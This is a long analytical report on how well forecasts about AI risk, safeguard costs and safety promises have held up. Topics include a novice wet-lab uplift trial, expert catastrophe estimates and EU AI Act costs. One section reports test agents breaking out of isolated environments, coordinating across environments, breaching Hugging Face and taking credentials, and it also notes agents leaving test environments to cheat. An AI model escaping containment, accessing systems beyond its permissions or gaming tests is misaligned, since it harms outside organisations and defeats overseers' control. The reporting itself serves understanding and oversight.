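A high score on a virology test shows that an AI system can answer virologists' questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

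Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Before the trial's results were available, 77 forecasters predicted them (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). The table compares their median answers, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, with the result and with what Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial.

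| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumption in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Bad luck might explain the error about the group without AI, but it cannot explain the error about the group with AI. If each person without AI had a 12% chance of succeeding, about nine of the 76 should have succeeded, and the chance of five or fewer successes was 9%. If each person with AI had a 27% chance, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes was about one in a million. Even with the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, that chance was only about 0.4%. But everyone in the trial faced the same tasks, so a single misjudgment of how hard those tasks were could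 account for the whole error.

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people with years of practice forget how much a beginner doesn't know. Most of their error came from overestimating novices in general rather than the effect of AI, which they expected to raise success by only a third. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but it held in more than three-quarters of the samples when Parry and colleagues resampled the answers.

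The trial is much less informative about how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success. With only nine successes, the 95% range for that ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the median forecaster's estimate of 2.3. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the steps of the tasks. So the forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI helps.

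The researchers overestimated their volunteers too. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% and calculated from these that about 75 people in each group would be enough. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. The error may therefore have less to do with AI than with a general tendency to overestimate the effects of interventions.

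### Why a high score gave novices so little help

Both results can be true because a test measures one step of a long process. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an experiment correctly and a 10% chance of then carrying it out successfully by hand. Her overall chance of success is 5%. An AI system that always produced a perfect plan would raise it only to 10%.

The volunteers' experience fits this account. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. AI also often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices would find these errors hard to catch. Volunteers with AI asked for the right materials about as often as those without it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in these tests. Unlike a virologist,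 a beginner often won't know what to ask or recognise a bad answer.

The volunteers may also have used AI badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. But those who used AI more did no better in the only task with enough successes to compare.

Between weeks two and eight, the group with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Most officials who judge the danger of AI in a laboratory have never tried to use it in one, so they may resemble the group without AI.

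Earlier research had suggested that information alone helps an attacker little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an experiment at RAND in which 45 people planned a biological attack on paper. Those who had AI as well as the internet did not write significantly better plans than those who had only the internet. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and a way to release the pathogen. The laboratory trial gave its volunteers the materials and equipment.

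The trial's models are now more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the best systems could do, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked about a repeat of the trial, the median forecast for success with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that they overestimated AI in the laboratory, so they may now underestimate it, as most of them did on other measures of AI progress.

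Learning the result changed their view of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought the risk would be 0.7% if a trial showed AI raising success from 5% to 25%, so they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the original 0.3%.

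The 0.3% is odd because it matches the figure from the earlier survey by Williams and colleagues. The experts in that survey had said the figure would be 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and AI had passed it by the time of the later forecast. The panels had different members, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so no expert was necessarily inconsistent. But people may react more strongly to a hypothetical advance described in a question about epidemics than to the same advance when it happens.

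A government that corrected only one of these errors could end up further from the truth. If it moved the dates for AI's abilities earlier but kept the old beliefs about what each ability would allow novices to do, it would exaggerate the danger. If it accepted the trial's result but kept the old dates, it would probably underestimate the danger. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of the harm itself. The trial measured one step towards an epidemic, and an estimate of 0.3% a year would be hard to refute even after decades without an epidemic.

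### Probabilities of catastrophe

This difficulty is greater for the largest catastrophes. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

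The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025 with their estimates of several long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate. Short-term skill may still matter, because scores on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck, which would hide a weak link. But nobody can use the tournament to show that the high estimates or the low ones come from better forecasters.

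Superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI's test scores but better at predicting the laboratory trial, so these two checks also favour neither side. Someone who expected less of AI on every question would have had the same record without any special insight into the test scores or the trial.

Experts gave far higher probabilities in a study of near-term harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage by late 2030. The experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took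 no new measures against AI's risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

Part of the gap between these figures and the tournament's comes from different definitions of catastrophe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cyber crime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If an expert added up the losses from many attacks that used AI, a few bad years of ordinary crime could reach $100 billion and count as a catastrophe. The tournament's catastrophes involved about 800 million deaths, and its participants put the risk by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

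The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the tournament's are medians. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so AI Impacts' argument about selection applies, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to specialise in it.

The 24 risks should not be added up, because the categories overlap and a single disaster might count under several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the chance of the likeliest risk, about 12% with the practical measures. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for deciding how large any of them is. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure. They describe their numbers as a summary of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies,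 and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

### The objection that these numbers have no method behind them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI to be useful. Forecasters can also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for giant asteroids, having observed thousands of small impacts and learned how size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how people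 will govern it.

The only remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer. They accept that a forecaster's good record can make an unexplained judgment about elections or wars worth trusting, but argue that no record could be long enough to do so for very rare events.

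Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she reports any probability below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. They answer different sets of questions, about events ranging from almost impossible to almost certain. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score. The second forecaster's habit affects only one question in a hundred, and on those questions it worsens her average score by less than 0.0001, so luck on the other questions has a much larger effect.

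A better-designed test would need far fewer questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. A tournament could therefore expose someone who habitually exaggerates small risks. It would have to use questions about risks such as floods or bankruptcies, which resolve often enough to score, and a sceptic could still doubt that skill in judging those risks carries over to AI.

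Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. They make the same argument about selection among AI researchers, and add that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They chose not to examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, and those are the people who cite high estimates.

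The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, they wrote that current estimates were "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024". They added that they were not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead and that they support numerical forecasts on most other subjects.

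Murray and colleagues have tried to build an explicit method for estimating a narrower danger, AI's use in cyber attacks. For each of nine kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. They estimate these quantities first without AI and then for AI systems with particular benchmark scores. Because the method is explicit, a critic can say which of the four quantities is wrong. But the estimates of AI's effect still come from judgment, supplied by nine human experts for one kind of attack and by language models simulating experts for the rest. If each quantity were double its true value, the result would be 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

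Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Their claim is also a forecast with no validated method behind it. The reply has merit because officials who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide whether to act, and if they do nothing, they are treating the risk as too small to justify the expense.

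People may not need a precise estimate of the risk to decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, so someone who believes the risk is 0.38% and someone who believes it is 3% should both support it. If the measure costs $10 billion, the risk has to be above 2%, and they will disagree.

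That partly matches Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They and their critics still disagree about measures that have serious drawbacks and would be worthwhile only if the risk were high. Better forecasting might not resolve that, because the two sides also disagree about who should have to prove their case.

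### When AI agents left their test environments

If prevention fails, the harm depends on how soon somebody notices and whether they can stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking skills and used weaker safeguards than it does for its public products.

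The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the first unapproved internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent first reached the internet from a closed environment | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after agents caused an outage | 40 |
| 8 July | OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service, and agents got back onto the internet | 43 |
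| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | 46 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | 51 |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected it to the attack on Hugging Face | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | 56 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a full technical report | 92 |

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to realise that its agents were responsible, and told the public a day later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by its 16 July announcement, though it did not yet know who was behind it.

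Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and OpenAI says that the agents ran code on dozens of servers. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents, all in environments that were supposed to be separate, were involved in the unapproved communication from 7 to 13 July.

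The known damage was small by comparison. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. As with the virology test and the laboratory trial, an alarming ability did not lead to equally serious harm. But this time the agents had entered production systems and taken passwords and keys that someone malicious could have used to do much more damage.

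OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the test environments were closed and the agents were separate from one another. After the outage, it assumed the problem was fixed and restarted the tests, but the agents were back on the internet the day the repair was finished. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the agents communicating with one another and accessing the internet in late May, but the people in charge of the July response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. NASA's managers had likewise known of the damage to the Shuttle's seals before Challenger's last flight.

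These mistaken assumptions about isolation don't establish a bias in forecasting. Measuring bias would require many predictions, made before the tests, of whether agents would escape, and a count of how often they did. Nobody appears to have recorded even one such prediction for these tests, and a single prediction would be weak evidence about the calibration of OpenAI's staff unless they had thought an escape impossible.

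Statements made after the attack are no substitute for earlier forecasts. One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of AGI assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than they did. She called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her reaction is informative because she studies these risks for a living, but it doesn't show what chance she would have given such an attack beforehand.

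It is also unclear how common such failures are. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments to cheat on tasks. In a first scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside organisation, though a first scan can miss things. A list of incidents also leaves out the tests in which nothing went wrong, just as a list of failed predictions leaves out the correct ones.

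METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and paused some of its training, so its next tests will not have the same chance of failure as those in July. If a company also recorded a probability of escape before each test, researchers could soon compare its forecasts with the number of escapes. A company that put the chance at 1% in each of 300 unrelated tests should expect about three escapes, and ten would be very strong evidence that it was overconfident in its isolation.

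## What safety rules and safeguards cost compared with predictions

Regulators have overestimated the cost of health, safety and environmental rules at least as often as they have underestimated it. Large projects, by contrast, usually cost more than their planners forecast. If the same were true of safety measures, governments would adopt AI safeguards without realising how much money or performance they were giving up.

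### Total cost and cost per unit

The best-known comparison is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), economists at Resources for the Future, an American research institute. It compares regulators' forecasts with later estimates of the actual cost for 28 rules. The regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

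Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) explained the method in an earlier working paper on 25 rules. They looked for rules that had both a forecast by the regulator and a detailed later study, usually by an independent analyst. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or, for a single-figure forecast, within 25% of that figure. They left out forecasts by industry, which has a reason to exaggerate costs.

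The pattern was different for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. According to the working paper, the two main American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), overestimated unit costs for six rules, underestimated them for six and forecast them accurately for seven.

A rule's total cost depends on how much pollution it removes and the cost of removing each unit. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If only half comply, the total cost is $10 million and the benefit is also halved, even though the forecast of cost per factory was exactly right.

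Total spending on a safety rule can be misleadingly low when companies don't fully follow it. A consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend $91 million to comply with OSHA's rule on fumes from coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking. They spent only $5 million to $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply with the rule, which they found too expensive. Harrington and colleagues concluded that the cost per unit had been higher than forecast.

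Other rules did cost less than expected. OSHA's technical consultant forecast that a limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, would cost $1 billion. It actually cost between $228 million and $278 million, partly because manufacturers began using a better production process within a year of the rule.

### The price of cutting acid rain

In 1990 the US Congress limited power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The government gave companies permits to emit it, and companies that cut their emissions cheaply could sell the permits they no longer needed. Industry had warned that the cuts could cost up to $1,500 a ton, but permits were trading for about $150 by the late 1990s. Some people concluded that the government had overestimated the cost tenfold.

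The government's forecasts for the first phase, which began in 1995, were much closer than that. The table uses figures that Harrington and colleagues collected from several studies.

| First phase of sulphur dioxide trading | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per year | $450–860 million | $726–832 million |
| Cost of removing one more ton | $199–226 | $180 |
| Price of a permit for one ton | $250 | About $125 |

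The total cost was within the forecast range even though each ton of sulphur dioxide cost less to remove than expected. Companies had spent heavily on scrubbers, which remove the gas from smoke, and had cut emissions more than required so that they could save permits for later.

The second phase was forecast to cost $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year by 2010, and later studies lowered this to between $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion. Those studies appeared before the phase began in 2000, so their figures were also forecasts. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, estimated in retrospect that the whole programme cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year, substantially less than forecast. But Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, found that the few estimates of the actual total were not vastly different from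 EPA's own. The two papers may disagree partly because they compare the cost with different forecasts.

Much of the saving came from changes outside the programme. The government had stopped setting railway freight rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest fell by more than half. Schmalensee and Stavins report that this accounted for about a third of the early cut in emissions. *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (2000) finds that, at power stations using low-sulphur coal, cheaper coal and better technology had lowered the cost of removing another ton of sulphur dioxide by over 50% since 1985. Companies saved money mainly because the law left them free to use the cheaper coal and better technology, and less because they could trade permits.

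### A larger official review

A later government review found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. The *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, from the White House budget office (OMB), applies the same 25% test to 47 federal rules, including 15 from the study of 28.

| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Not compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
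| Benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

Cost forecasts were too high slightly more often than too low only because of energy efficiency standards for household appliances. Without those standards, 12 forecasts were too high and 12 too low. EPA's forecasts were too high in six cases, accurate in six and too low in six. The earlier study also included state and foreign regulators, which overestimated unit costs more often than EPA and OSHA did, and this may explain part of the difference.

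The overestimates tended to be larger, though. OMB gives a size for five of the 12 underestimates, and none of those exceeded a factor of two. Seven overestimates did, and the largest, for a restriction on a strawberry pesticide, was by a factor of 24. In large projects, by contrast, the extreme errors are overruns. But many of the pesticide rules were small, and OMB doesn't give the size of the error for the coke oven rule or a similar rule on lead, where the required equipment proved unworkable.

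A rule can cost less than expected and still be a worse bargain if its benefits fall short by a larger proportion. Regulators overestimated the benefits of 19 rules and underestimated those of two. As a result, the ratio of benefits to costs was worse than forecast for 22 of the 47 rules and better for 14.

None of these samples is representative. OMB's 47 rules are less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period, and nobody knows whether researchers tended to choose unusual ones. Harrington and colleagues worried that their sample had too many rules based on market incentives, which economists like to study, because regulators had overestimated the cost of seven out of eight of them. Later work has not settled the matter. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits in 34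 comparisons. EPA (2014) called its four case studies insufficient for broad conclusions.

### Why rules and projects go wrong in different ways

Firms often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect. Regulators commonly have to show that compliance is possible, so they estimate the cost of equipment that already exists, and firms buy that equipment only if they can't find anything cheaper. Fraas and colleagues reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and found that firms had complied with ten of them in substantially different ways than EPA expected. Flexible rules make this easier. According to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), EPA reached the same conclusion when it reappraised its limits on mercury from power stations.

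Regulators also get much of their information from the industry they regulate. A company may exaggerate a rule's cost to discourage it, but an honest company may also give a high figure. An engineer can price standard equipment in an afternoon, while finding a cheaper solution might take months, which is a poor use of time if the rule may never take effect.

Corrections can push cost estimates higher. Suppose a regulator makes ten estimates, five too high and five too low by the same amount. Industry complains about the low ones and gets three corrected, but nobody complains about the high ones. Five estimates are still too high and only two are too low, although the regulator had no bias to begin with.

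Regulators may also expect a rule to affect more firms or workers than it does, as OSHA did with its limit on cotton dust in textile mills. They sometimes soften a rule just before issuing it, without updating the cost estimate. Harrington and colleagues thought this was common but had only anecdotal evidence.

Harrington and colleagues were puzzled that new technology would make rules, but not public projects, cheaper than expected. Incentives may explain part of the difference. A government agency and its contractor both want their project to go ahead, so neither gains by drawing attention to rising costs, and some planners deliberately understate them. A company that has to pay to comply with a rule, however, will protest if the estimate is too low. Harrington and colleagues note that governments are more likely to underestimate the cost of a regulatory programme that is also a public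 investment, such as cleaning up toxic waste sites.

For AI, this suggests looking at who made the forecast. AI companies have a strong incentive to point out anything a regulator leaves out of its estimate of what a law will cost them. But managers planning their own company's security programme are more like railway planners, and may underestimate the cost for the same reasons.

The studies also mainly count direct costs, such as equipment and running expenses. They leave out managers' time and the products that companies never develop because of a rule. In some economic models, the long-run cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending. Estimates of these effects within firms vary widely. One study of 11 industries found that each dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised total costs by 80 cents, because of savings elsewhere, while a study of the steel industry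 found increases of up to $12. An AI safeguard can have similar hidden costs if it makes a model slower or less useful.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Few AI laws are old enough to compare their actual costs with forecasts. The best-known cost forecasts are for the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

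The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast a much higher cost than the Commission did. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also estimated that a small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Tech Monitor reports that the forecast annual cost passes €10 billion by 2025, which is at least twenty times the top of the Commission's range. Tech Monitor also describes the think tank's parent organisation as pro-industry.

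Both sides used the same research. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, pointed out in a reply that the Center's figures rested on a study that CEPS and two consultancies had done for the Commission. Most of the gap must therefore come from how each side used that study.

The €400,000 figure seems to assume that a company has no quality management system, the procedures it uses to control how it designs and tests products. The study estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000. That is a reasonable upper limit for a company starting from nothing, but a maker of medical devices will usually have such a system already, and a company with ten AI products doesn't need a separate system for each.

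The total also depends on how much AI counts as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to qualify. Suppose European companies spend €50 billion a year on AI and compliance adds 10% to the cost of whatever the law covers. Compliance would then cost €500 million a year if the law covers a tenth of that spending, and €5 billion if it covers all of it. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate much ordinary software. Regulators have previously misjudged how much a rule would cover, as with cotton dust, but they have usually overestimated it.

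Nobody can yet say which forecast was closer. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised the Commission's analysis and also commented on the Center's, but they too were writing about a proposal. In March 2026, the head of an industry association used the same total in the headline of an opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The main duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by then, and the EU has since postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies may have spent money preparing, but any figure for the full cost of complying is still a forecast.

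Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of an earlier draft of these duties as a percentage of the total investment in building a model. No developer appears to have published what it has spent on complying, so nobody can check this forecast either.

### The computing cost of a safeguard

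Companies can measure some drawbacks of a safeguard directly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters that check users' requests and a model's answers against written rules about what the model may help with. They are mainly meant to stop people getting help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Their two obvious drawbacks are that they need extra computing and block some harmless requests by mistake.

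In early 2025 Anthropic reported that the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it described a new version that added about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the filters' cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million a year.

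Most of the saving came from no longer running a computationally intensive check on every conversation. The new version first runs a small check that uses signals the main model has already computed, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. Suppose the small check adds 0.5% to the total computation, and the larger filter would add 25% if it examined every conversation. If the filter examines only 2% of conversations, it adds another 0.5%, for a total of 1%.

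Anyone who had used the 2025 figure to predict the overhead a year later would have given an estimate more than 20 times the actual figure. Regulators made a similar mistake when they priced existing equipment and did not foresee cheaper methods. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a forecast of the overhead, so the drop doesn't test anyone's prediction. The figures also come from the company itself and leave out the salaries of the people who built the filters. Companies are more likely to publicise a safeguard that became cheaper than one that became more expensive, so this one success doesn't show how the cost of safeguards usually changes.

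### Keeping model weights from foreign states

Costs are more likely to exceed forecasts when a company tries to protect its model weights from a foreign government. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A 2024 RAND report described five levels of security for weights. The highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no company could reach it yet and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

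This work is more like a large IT project than a typical environmental rule. The company has to rebuild computer systems that depend on one another, and IT projects are especially prone to extreme cost overruns. It may also need new buildings and specially made hardware, with few similar projects to learn from. Unlike a pollutant, a foreign intelligence agency will look for a way around a new security control, so the company may have to keep adding more.

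Much of the cost of security may not appear in a company's accounts, which may record only what it paid for guards and equipment. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research, and new controls slow its researchers by 5% because they need permission to use the model weights and can't work from home. The lost work is worth about $100 million a year, or $300 million if the slowdown is 15%.

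Costs could also turn out lower. Engineers may find cheaper ways to keep weights encrypted while a model is running, governments may pay for some of the protection, and companies could share designs instead of each inventing its own. No AI developer appears to have published both a forecast and a final cost for securing its weights against states, so the argument that developers will underestimate this cost rests on the comparison with other projects.

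Even a published figure for the cost of protecting model weights from a state would be hard to interpret, because nobody can measure that protection as directly as power stations measured their sulphur dioxide. The stations had to monitor their emissions continuously and pay $2,000 for each ton over their permits, so almost all of them complied, and their low costs were good evidence that compliance was cheap. If an AI company budgets and spends $200 million on security that needed $600 million, its forecast will look accurate, but the weights will still be exposed, and the company may not find out until someone has stolen them.

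## How long safety research and regulation take compared with promises

AI developers and governments have promised to finish several pieces of safety work by particular dates. By late 2026, they had missed, dropped or changed most of the best-known promises. This looks like the planning fallacy, but a promise can fail as easily because priorities changed as because the forecast was bad.

### What became of the best-known promises

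| Promise | Made | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Abandoned by the original team in May 2024; date not yet reached |
| OpenAI: give that work 20% of the computing power secured so far | July 2023 | Over four years | Far behind when the team ended, according to former insiders |
| Anthropic: hold back more capable models until their safeguards are ready | September 2023 | No date | Changed in February 2026 |
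| Sixteen companies at the Seoul summit: publish safety frameworks | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met by some, missed by others |
| European standards bodies: write technical standards for the AI Act | May 2023 | April 2025 | Missed |
| European Union: apply the main duties for high-risk AI | 2024 | August 2026 | Changed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most problems in a model | April 2025 | 2027 | Open |

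OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the most ambitious of these goals, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team, explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that it planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success.

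The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI disbanded the team after both its leaders had left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to the promised computing power, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 5% a year for four years or less at first, such as 1% or 2% a year, with most of the rest in the fourth year. If it meant the second, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken it until the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

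OpenAI has since broken up other teams with related jobs. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI reassigned the seven members of a group that promoted its mission of making AI benefit everyone. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and transferred its duties to other groups. Work can continue after a team ends, so we can't tell from these changes how much safety research OpenAI stopped.

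Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which could mean the start or the end of the year. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) dates the essay to April 2025.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei also says he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. The 2027 goal in the same essay is less demanding, and it is a target, which a leader may set early to make people work faster. Missing it would not prove that he was overconfident unless he had also said it was likely to be met.

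Anthropic now uses interpretability to assess new models and includes the evidence in its published reports on them. This use of interpretability still falls well short of reliably detecting most problems. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability will not be enough to catch a deceptive model and should be one of several kinds of check.

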